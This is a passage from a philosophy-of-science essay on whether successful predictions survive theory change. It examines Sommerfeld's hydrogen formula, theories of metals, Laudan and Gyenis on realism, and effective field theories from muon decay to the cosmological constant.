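Spin brings the whole numbers back by adding or subtracting another half. For *l* = 1, the result is 1½ + ½ = 2 or 1½ − ½ = 1, and for *l* = 0 only ½ + ½ = 1 is possible. In *Semiclassical quantisation rules for the Dirac and Pauli equations*, Keppeler (2003) derived a general rule in which waves and spin each add a correction of this kind, and concluded that the two corrections cancel by accident in hydrogen. Ralph Kronig had already called the agreement "perhaps the most remarkable numerical coincidence in the history of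 physics".

### Luck or shared structure

In *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?*, Vickers (2010) judged that explaining Sommerfeld's success by the truth of his assumptions was "almost certainly impossible", but he later changed his mind. The theory had problems. For instance, it gave the energy levels but not which jumps between them occur, and between 1916 and 1926 physicists tried six versions of the missing rules without finding one that fitted perfectly. Vickers does not accept these problems as an excuse for realists, because most physicists at the time were satisfied with the theory of hydrogen, and he thinks a modern realist should not overrule them with hindsight.

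Vickers treats Sommerfeld's theory as covering only atoms with one electron and no magnetic field, which sets aside many of its failures. This seems a little too generous to the physicists of the time, because the electron orbits had also given the wrong frequencies for the way gases bend light, as Bohr noticed early on. Physicists in 1920 therefore had some reason to doubt the orbits, whatever they thought of the formula.

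Vickers now argues that the two theories share the structure that produces the formula. He starts with hydrogen without relativity, where the energy depends only on the sum of the two whole numbers. Treating the electron as a wave adds a half to each number, so their sum rises by one and is still a whole number, and the list of energies does not change. He thinks that what Sommerfeld's mechanics left out made no difference to that list.

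Spin is harder to set aside, since textbooks say that it causes the fine structure. Vickers answers that Dirac found that spin followed from his relativistic equation, without having to assume it. In Sommerfeld's theory, relativity instead makes the electron's orbit turn. In 1983 the physicist Lawrence Biedenharn showed that the two calculations correspond closely. Sommerfeld had used a rotating frame of reference in which the orbit no longer turns, and a matching step in Dirac's calculation makes the spin disappear. Vickers concludes that the turning orbit plays the same role in Sommerfeld's theory as spin does in Dirac's. He also objects to describing this as a case of cancelling errors, because nobody can remove spin from Dirac's theory and keep the rest.

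Suslov (2024), in *The "Sommerfeld Puzzle" and Its Extensions*, sides with those who see a coincidence. Quantum rules like Sommerfeld's normally only approximate the exact solution of a wave equation. Suslov shows that, with a standard correction, they give the exact energies for a class of problems, including some models of vibrating molecules and versions of hydrogen in any number of dimensions. Most of these problems have different symmetries, which counts against Werner Heisenberg's suggestion that a symmetry common to Sommerfeld's and Dirac's treatments might explain the match.

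Suslov's result explains how such simple rules can give exact energies. One can prove the agreement for a whole class of problems, so "coincidence" is an odd word for it. But the result does not explain why Sommerfeld's *k* should match *j* + ½, because Sommerfeld did not start from Dirac's equation. The result also suggests that the shared mathematics is not specific to electrons in atoms.

The pion provides a better test. Physicists can make atoms in which a pion, a particle without spin, takes the place of an electron. In orbits far enough from the nucleus for nuclear forces to matter little, the measured fine structure agrees with Schrödinger's spinless equation, which gives *l* + ½ where Sommerfeld's formula has the whole number *k*. But Sommerfeld's derivation uses only a particle's mass and charge, so it would wrongly give whole numbers for a pion too. Vickers discounts the spinless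 equation as not properly relativistic quantum mechanics, but this reply is less convincing given the equation's success with pions. Shared structure can explain why the formula has the same form in both theories, but Sommerfeld was lucky that the electron has spin ½.

The match in form is also harder to interpret than it looks. Stemeroff argues that mathematical structure represents something physical only within a wider theoretical framework, which may not survive a change of theory. In Sommerfeld's theory, *k* measures the angular momentum of an orbit, while the corresponding number in Dirac's formula also includes spin. A structural realist can say that something with this pattern of values exists, but Sommerfeld was wrong about what it was.

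Vickers accepts some of this. He thinks the success should have raised physicists' confidence in the mathematics a great deal and their confidence in the orbits only a little. He also notes that several different sets of assumptions lead to the same energy levels. This makes it less surprising that a false theory got them right, but it also makes the success weaker evidence for Sommerfeld's own assumptions.

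### Explaining a predecessor's success

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars usually gets the credit for the requirement that a new theory explain why its predecessor succeeded as far as it did. This is weaker than requiring the old theory to be a limiting case of the new one, because the new theory does not have to preserve the old one's laws or entities. Some realists treat the fact that new theories meet Sellars's requirement as evidence that science is approaching the truth.

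Laudan dismissed the requirement that a new theory explain its predecessor's success, because he thought we should choose between theories by their confirmed consequences. On his view, a new theory with fewer of these than the old one is not the better choice, even if it explains the old one's success. Sommerfeld's theory of metals supports him. It gives a better Lorenz number than Drude's theory and a far better heat capacity, and both would be good reasons to adopt it even if nobody had noticed that errors in Drude's calculation cancelled.

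Laudan also objected that "explaining" an old theory's success is ambiguous. It can mean showing that the old theory shares many predictions with the new one, and that the new theory's predictions are correct. But people who believe nothing about unobservable things can accept that explanation too. A realist needs the new theory's *truth* to explain the old theory's success. Laudan argued that it cannot, because approximate truth does not guarantee that the new theory itself will succeed, let alone a different one.

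His point holds if the realist says only that the new theory is approximately true. But physicists can be much more specific about metals. They say that electrons near the Fermi energy move about ten times faster than Drude thought, and that only a small fraction of the electrons can absorb heat. These claims explain why Drude's Lorenz number was wrong by a factor of only about 2.2. They also explain why his heat capacity was much too large, which a list of shared predictions would not. This explanation will not persuade someone who doubts all claims about unobservable things, because they can still treat the calculation as a useful device.

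Sellars's requirement is even less useful to someone who wants to believe the *older* theory. Sommerfeld's theory of metals explains Drude's success, and Dirac's theory explains Sommerfeld's success with hydrogen, so both meet the requirement. But in both cases, part of the explanation is that errors in the older theory happened to offset each other. By contrast, general relativity explains Newton's success with the planets by showing that his law is very nearly right in the solar system. To use the requirement to support realism, one would have to consider what the explanation is, not just whether there is one.

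### From surviving predictions to realism

An optimist like Gyenis can count both cases as favourable, because after 1928 physicists could still predict the ratio of a metal's conductivities and the spacing of hydrogen's lines, and could still tell apart the situations that these predictions distinguish, even though nobody believed in the classical gas or the elliptical orbits any more. But these abilities would have survived whether the past theories succeeded because they were roughly right or because their errors cancelled, so we cannot tell which happened from their survival alone.

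A theory gives no support to realism if its correct predictions turn out to be spurious. Even if they are genuine, the realist needs further evidence about the assumptions behind them. The best evidence comes from combining the same assumption with different ones in several calculations, since errors that cancel in one calculation are unlikely to cancel in all. The classical electron gas passed one test of this kind and failed two. The value of the electron's charge has passed many, in experiments on oil drops, electrolysis and the noise in electric currents, and physicists have kept it through every later change in their theories of the electron.

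## Reasons to expect future theories to keep present successes

Even if new theories in physics have always kept the correct predictions of older ones, we need some reason to think that this will continue. Someone may have caught the same train every day for ten years because they always arrive early, or because the train always runs late. If the train has been late, the record will end when the railway improves. Optimists about physics have two explanations for its record. One is how physicists choose theories, and the other is how little low-energy phenomena depend on what happens at high energies.

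### A norm against losing success

Gyenis thinks physicists are very unlikely to discard a theory completely if they would then lose the ability to tell some situations apart. He regards this reluctance as part of the ethos that holds their community together, and makes an exception only for serious pressure from the rest of society. Norton's material theory of induction requires a fact about the subject to justify each induction, and Gyenis says the sociology of physics provides one for his own. He therefore considers his induction much stronger than the pessimists', but he leaves the details for later work.

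This norm seems to conflict with Laudan's account of how scientists choose theories. Putnam had claimed that scientists try to preserve the mechanisms of earlier theories as often as possible. Laudan replied that, if this were true, scientists would often have rejected new theories for failing to do so, and he found hardly any examples outside mechanics. As far as he knew, nobody had criticised the wave theory of light for dropping the mechanisms of the particle theory. If scientists have any general rule, he wrote, it is to accept an empirically successful theory whether or not it contains its predecessor's laws and mechanisms.

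Laudan was writing about mechanisms, whereas Gyenis's norm is about keeping successes. A physicist in the 1820s could have followed both by giving up Newton's particles of light but requiring Fresnel's wave theory to give the right angles for reflection and refraction. The two views differ only when a new theory has many new successes but lacks some old ones. Laudan's rule allows physicists to accept such a theory and forget the old one, and he believed that scientists had sometimes lost confirmed predictions in this way. Gyenis expects them to keep using the old theory for the successes the new one lacks. Around 1920, physicists did this for the bending of light by gases, although one case does not show that they always will.

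### Recovering general relativity

Physicists searching for a quantum theory of gravity are applying the norm before they have a successor to choose. General relativity ignores quantum effects, and most physicists expect it to fail at distances near the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. They disagree about what should replace it but agree that any replacement must reproduce its results wherever astronomers have confirmed them. For example, in 1974 astronomers discovered a pair of neutron stars whose orbit shrinks as they give off gravitational waves. The measured rate of shrinking agrees with general relativity to within about 0.2 per cent, and few physicists would defend a quantum theory that got it wrong by 5 per cent.

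String theorists count it in their theory's favour that strings can move consistently only through a space-time that obeys Einstein's equations, apart from tiny corrections. In loop quantum gravity, which builds space out of discrete pieces, nobody has fully shown how to recover the smooth space-time of general relativity. Its supporters and critics both treat this as a problem to solve rather than an acceptable loss. But few in either camp insist that smooth space-time be a basic ingredient of the new theory, so Laudan's point about mechanisms applies here too.

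Einstein's search for general relativity shows that physicists can apply the norm wrongly. In 1912 and 1913 he considered equations very close to the ones he finally adopted, but rejected them partly because he thought they did not yield Newton's theory for weak and steady gravity. He had assumed that space itself must be flat in such cases, and he mistook this assumption for part of Newton's success. Newton's successes did not require flat space, because slow-moving planets hardly respond to the curvature of space. In late 1915 Einstein finally returned to equations like the ones he had rejected.

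### Selection by physicists

In 1980 van Fraassen compared science to natural selection, arguing that present theories are successful because scientists have discarded the unsuccessful ones. A norm against losing success could explain the optimist's record in the same way. If physicists accept only theories that keep the old successes, every theory they accept will keep them, just as every member of a club for tall people is tall. The record would then reflect how physicists choose theories and provide very little evidence about nature.

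However, the norm does not guarantee that anybody will find a successor that keeps the old successes. If nobody does, physicists can still obey the norm by keeping the old theory alongside the new one. The norm therefore supports only the prediction that physicists' theories *together* will keep every success. A single theory, general relativity, covers both the orbits that Newton could explain and the one he could not, and this is partly a fact about nature.

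An optimist who relies on the norm also has to assume that nature will continue to behave as it has. If gravity began to weaken next year, Newtonian calculations would stop working, however committed physicists were to preserving them. Laudan's kind of pessimist does not dispute this assumption.

If physicists broke the norm, Gyenis's prediction would be false even though nature had not changed. In 1948 the Soviet authorities suppressed genetics in favour of the theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. For over fifteen years, Soviet biologists could not openly use Mendel's laws to predict how traits would appear in offspring. The laws still held, biologists elsewhere went on using them, and Soviet biologists returned to them in the mid-1960s. Gyenis makes an exception for this sort of pressure, but the case also shows that scientists can recover from a loss if others have kept the theory.

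Scientists might also give up a success because they don't recognise it as one. In the nineteenth century the British navy replaced lemon juice, which prevents scurvy, with lime juice that contained much less vitamin C. Few people noticed the difference at first, because steamships had shortened most voyages. When polar explorers who had taken lime juice still got scurvy, many doctors concluded that the disease came from tainted meat. Physicists usually work under better controlled conditions, but they too can apply the norm only to successes they recognise.

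### How heavy particles can go unnoticed

The second explanation comes from physics. An effective theory is one that physicists use within a limited range of energies or distances. Its equations include a scale at which physicists expect the theory to fail. An effective field theory is an effective theory of quantum fields, whose disturbances physicists detect as particles.

Suppose that two light particles interact by exchanging a heavy one of mass *M*. Let *E* be the energy that the heavy particle carries between them, in units where the speed of light and *ħ* are both 1, so that masses and energies have the same units. Ignoring momentum, the strength of the interaction is proportional to

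*g*²/(*M*² − *E*²) = (*g*²/*M*²)(1 + *E*²/*M*² + *E*⁴/*M*⁴ + …)

where *g* measures how strongly the heavy particle interacts with the light ones. If *E* is far below *M*, the first term gives nearly the whole answer. Experimenters can then measure the single number *g*²/*M*², but they cannot find *g* and *M* separately, or even tell whether a heavy particle is involved. When physicists do not know what lies at high energies, they write a cutoff, Λ, in place of *M* and expect corrections that shrink as powers of *E*/Λ.

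In Enrico Fermi's 1934 theory of the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity, a neutron turns into a proton, an electron and a neutrino at a single point, with no heavy particle carrying the force. The strength of the interaction is a constant, *G*, of about 1.17 × 10⁻⁵ per GeV². (A GeV is a billion electronvolts, slightly more than the energy in a proton's mass.) Physicists now think the force comes from the exchange of W bosons, which were discovered in 1983 and have a mass, *M*, of about 80.4 GeV. Fermi's constant is then √2*g*²/8*M*², where *g* is the strength with which W bosons interact with other particles.

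Muons, which are heavier relatives of electrons, decay through this force into an electron and two neutrinos. In its modern form, Fermi's theory gives a muon of mass *m* an average lifetime of about

*ħ* × 192π³/(*G*²*m*⁵) ≈ 2.19 microseconds

which is very close to the measured 2.20. This is not an independent test, because physicists use the muon's lifetime to measure *G*. But they can then predict the lifetime of the tau, a similar particle with about 16.8 times the muon's mass. Since the rate depends on *m*⁵, a tau should decay into an electron and two neutrinos about 1.35 million times faster than a muon does. Taus decay in this way 17.8 per cent of the time, so their lifetime should be

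0.178 × 2.20 × 10⁻⁶ / (1.35 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻¹³ seconds

and the measured value is also 2.9 × 10⁻¹³.

Leaving out the W boson makes almost no difference to the muon. The W changes the muon's decay rate by a fraction of only

(3/5)(*m*/*M*)² = 0.6 × (0.1057/80.4)² ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁶

or one part in a million. At higher energies the W matters much more. The first correction to the strength of the interaction, *E*²/*M*², is about 1.5 per cent at 10 GeV and 25 per cent at 40 GeV, and near 80 GeV the series is useless. Physicists knew long before 1983 that Fermi's theory had to fail somewhere. According to the theory, particles become more and more likely to scatter as their energy rises, and at several hundred GeV the probability exceeds 1. This calculation gave only an upper limit, because the theory becomes inaccurate well before that.

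*Abstraction, Explanation, and Effective Field Theories* (2025) uses the muon's lifetime to argue that an effective theory's explanation can stand in for one from a more complete theory, because the more complete theory justifies what the effective theory leaves out. We can check this for Fermi's theory of muon decay because we have the Standard Model, the current theory of particles and every force except gravity. Physicists in 1950 could not check it, and we cannot check it for the Standard Model because we don't have a more complete theory.

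A theory can also be wrong about low energies even though heavy particles have little effect there. Fermi's original theory had full mirror symmetry, but Wu's 1957 experiment with radioactive cobalt showed that this symmetry is violated. The electrons in that experiment had energies far below a thousandth of a GeV, so the W's large mass does not explain the failure. Physicists had to correct the theory at energies where it was already successful.

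### Mercury and the next term

Effective theories need not involve quantum fields. Rivat (2020), in *Effective Theories and Infinite Idealizations*, builds one from Newton's theory of gravity. A physicist who suspects that the inverse-square law fails at short distances can add terms to the acceleration:

(*GM*/*r*²)(1 + *a*₁*r*₀/*r* + *a*₂(*r*₀/*r*)² + …)

where *G* is now Newton's constant, *M* is the mass of the attracting body, *r*₀ is an unknown length, and the *a*'s are unknown numbers, presumably not far from 1. At distances much greater than *r*₀, each term is far smaller than the one before. If a new theory gives slightly different predictions at those distances, physicists can adjust the *a*'s to match it. Rivat thinks this gives some support to the claim that the effective theory's description of large distances will survive.

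James Wells has argued, according to *Bottoms Up* (2022), that physicists could have used this kind of reasoning in the late nineteenth century to point the way from Mercury's orbit towards general relativity. Rivat's series shows how this might have worked. The term with *a*₁ makes an orbit turn by an extra π*a*₁*r*₀/*p* radians in each revolution, where *p* measures the orbit's size and is about 55.5 million kilometres for Mercury. The unexplained 43 arcseconds a century come to about 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians per revolution, so

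*a*₁*r*₀ ≈ (5.0 × 10⁻⁷ × 55.5 million)/π ≈ 8.9 kilometres

General relativity suggests using 2*GM*/*c*² for *r*₀, which is about 3 kilometres for the sun. That makes *a*₁ about 3, which is of the expected size. Someone in 1890 might have noticed that 8.9 kilometres is six times *GM*/*c*² and wondered what the speed of light had to do with gravity. But they could not have learned from this number that space-time is curved, because many different theories could produce the same correction. For the same reason, we can be more confident in an effective theory's results at large distances than in its account of what produces them.

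### Realists who start from effective theories

Some realists think we can also use effective theories to decide which unobservable things to believe in. David Wallace, Porter Williams and James Fraser have each defended taking these theories seriously as descriptions of the world within their limits. In *Scientific Realism Made Effective*, Williams (2017) criticises philosophers who interpret a theory as if it were true at every distance, however short. These philosophers draw conclusions about what exists from the part of the theory that physicists trust least.

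Williams thinks we should believe in whatever is robust, meaning that we can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. For example, physicists often make calculations easier by replacing continuous space-time with a grid of points. If they do this in the simplest way for one kind of electron-like particle, the equations describe 16 kinds instead. Williams sees no reason to believe in the other 15, because what the equations imply about them depends on the spacing of the grid and how it is constructed, while the behaviour of the intended particle hardly changes. Physicists can apply this test to present theories, so it partly answers Kyle Stanford's complaint that realists pick out the reliable parts of theories only with hindsight.

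Fraser's *Towards a Realist View of Quantum Field Theory* relies on the renormalization group, a set of methods for working out how a theory changes when one averages over its finest details. Physicists remove the disturbances with the highest energies, adjust the rest of the theory to compensate, and repeat. In 1984 Joseph Polchinski proved, for a simple type of field with weak interactions, that theories with very different high-energy behaviour become nearly identical at low energies. The remaining differences shrink as powers of the ratio of the energy to the cutoff, the highest energy the theory includes. Physicists believe that the Standard Model behaves the same way. Fraser concludes that realists can believe in the large-scale features that all these theories share. Fraser (2018) had earlier suggested that what will survive may be easier to identify for one theory at a time than for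 science in general.

### Whether future physics will fit the framework

Ruetsche (2018), in *Renormalization Group Realism*, objects that this strategy makes the pessimist's doubts "retreat a level" without removing them. Physicists use the renormalization group to compare theories within one mathematical space, which contains quantum field theories with different interactions. If physicists have often failed to think of the right theory, they may also have failed to think of the right space of theories.

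Suppose that astronomers in 1800 had proved that small changes to Newton's force law hardly affect the planets' orbits. The proof would have covered many possible successors to Newton's theory, but not general relativity, in which gravity is not a force. General relativity still predicts nearly the same orbits, so a theory the proof doesn't cover can agree with the old one. But the proof would not have given the astronomers a reason to expect that agreement.

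Fraser concedes that results about the renormalization group cannot defeat historical scepticism on their own. He mentions a "folk theorem" of the physicist Steven Weinberg, which might make those results apply more widely. Roughly, it implies that any quantum theory will look like a quantum field theory at low enough energies if it approximately obeys special relativity at those energies and distant experiments do not affect one another's results. A quantum theory of gravity that met these conditions could then differ from quantum field theory in any way at the Planck length and still look like one at low energies.

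The folk theorem still relies on principles from present physics. Adlam (2022), in *Operational Theories as Structural Realism*, warns against assuming that simple principles will survive a change of theory, since earlier physicists were probably just as confident that parallel light rays never meet. The warning is fair, but Weinberg's conditions need to hold only at low energies, where physicists have tested them extensively. A pessimist who accepts those tests would have to expect a replacement for quantum theory itself, which is possible but is a more specific prediction than that physics will change in some way.

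Fraser also questions Stanford's assumption that present scientists are no better than Maxwell or Darwin at thinking of alternatives. With the renormalization group, physicists can work out the low-energy effects of a range of unknown changes without imagining each one. This seems to be an advantage over Maxwell, who had no similar method, though only for alternatives within that range.

### Doubts about the suppression itself

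*A Problem of Scale* (Ruetsche 2025) questions a standard use of the renormalization group. A theory is renormalizable if a finite number of measurements is enough to remove the infinities from its predictions. Most possible quantum field theories are not renormalizable, but the Standard Model is, and the usual explanation is that nonrenormalizable interactions fade at low energies.

Fermi's interaction is one of these other kinds, and its constant illustrates Ruetsche's objection most clearly. The constant has units of 1 over energy squared, so physicists multiply it by the square of some energy to get a pure number. The number shrinks if they use a cutoff that they gradually lower, but if they use one fixed high energy, it stays the same and the fading disappears. Ruetsche doubts that a choice made for convenience can support the explanation. She adds that the explanation leads us to expect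 effective theories to be renormalizable, although Fermi's theory is a standard example of one that isn't.

Her objection is weaker against the claim that an optimist needs. The W's correction to the muon's decay depends on the ratio of two measured masses, and physicists cannot change this ratio by choosing a different convention. But her example shows that a suppressed effect need not be negligible. Muons decay only because of the weak force, and they last as long as they do because the W is so heavy. If the W had twice the mass and *g* stayed the same, muons would last 16 times longer. A future theory might similarly add a very slow decay of the proton without disturbing any prediction that already works.

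Rivat raises a different difficulty, which remains even if future physics fits the framework. He looks for something that a realist could believe in and finds a problem with each candidate:

- A continuous field has properties at arbitrarily short distances, where the theory is unreliable.
- A field on a grid depends on an arbitrary choice of grid.
- Particles are hard to pin down, because averaging over fine details mixes the states of different kinds of particle.
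- Correlations between the field's values at distant points are so close to what detectors record that someone who believes only in observable things could accept them too.

Rivat suggests that realists might call a description true or false only relative to a range of distances. They could then say that continuous fields exist at large distances without implying anything about short ones. But this is a large concession, since realists usually want to say what is true without specifying a scale. *Small-r realism* holds that something like the realist's intuition is correct, but that finding a precise version of it is a long-standing problem that effective theories have not yet solved.

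### Gravity and the energy of empty space

Physicists can treat general relativity as an effective theory too. The first quantum correction then changes the Newtonian potential between two bodies by a fraction that is roughly the square of the ratio of the Planck length to the distance between them. At one metre this is about one part in 10⁷⁰. Any quantum theory of gravity that fits this framework will therefore recover general relativity's tested results almost perfectly.

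But there are reasons to doubt that gravity fits the framework at every energy. *Can we "effectivize" spacetime?* (2023) describes effective realism as an attractive version of realism, then challenges it. One general difficulty is that effective theories separate phenomena by distance, and a future theory might not treat distance as basic.

Gravity may also break the link between high energies and short distances. Physicists normally need more energy to examine smaller things, but enough energy in a small region should form a black hole, whose radius grows in proportion to the energy. Above about 10¹⁹ GeV, adding energy would therefore produce larger objects instead of revealing finer details. Physicists could then no longer assume that removing the highest energies first averages over the finest details. Today's most powerful collider reaches only about 14,000 GeV, far below this limit.

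The cosmological constant may be an example of high-energy physics affecting the largest distances. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, and the simplest explanation is that empty space has a small energy density. In the units used above, this density is about the fourth power of 0.0023 electronvolts. A particle's expected contribution grows as the fourth power of its mass, so heavy particles should matter *more* than light ones. Even the electron, with a mass of 511,000 electronvolts, should by this rough estimate contribute

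(511,000/0.0023)⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³³

times the observed total. The W boson's contribution should be larger still.

Physicists deal with this by measuring the total and assuming that unknown contributions cancel nearly all of the known ones. Astronomers' predictions then work as well as before. But the near-perfect cancellation makes it harder to trust the assumption that unknown numbers in an effective theory will be close to 1. As Rivat notes, physicists rely on that assumption when they estimate where an effective theory will fail. The muon calculation does not need it, because it uses measured masses. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for the expansion of the universe, so there an optimist has to rely more on physicists' refusal to accept a new theory that conflicts with the measured expansion.
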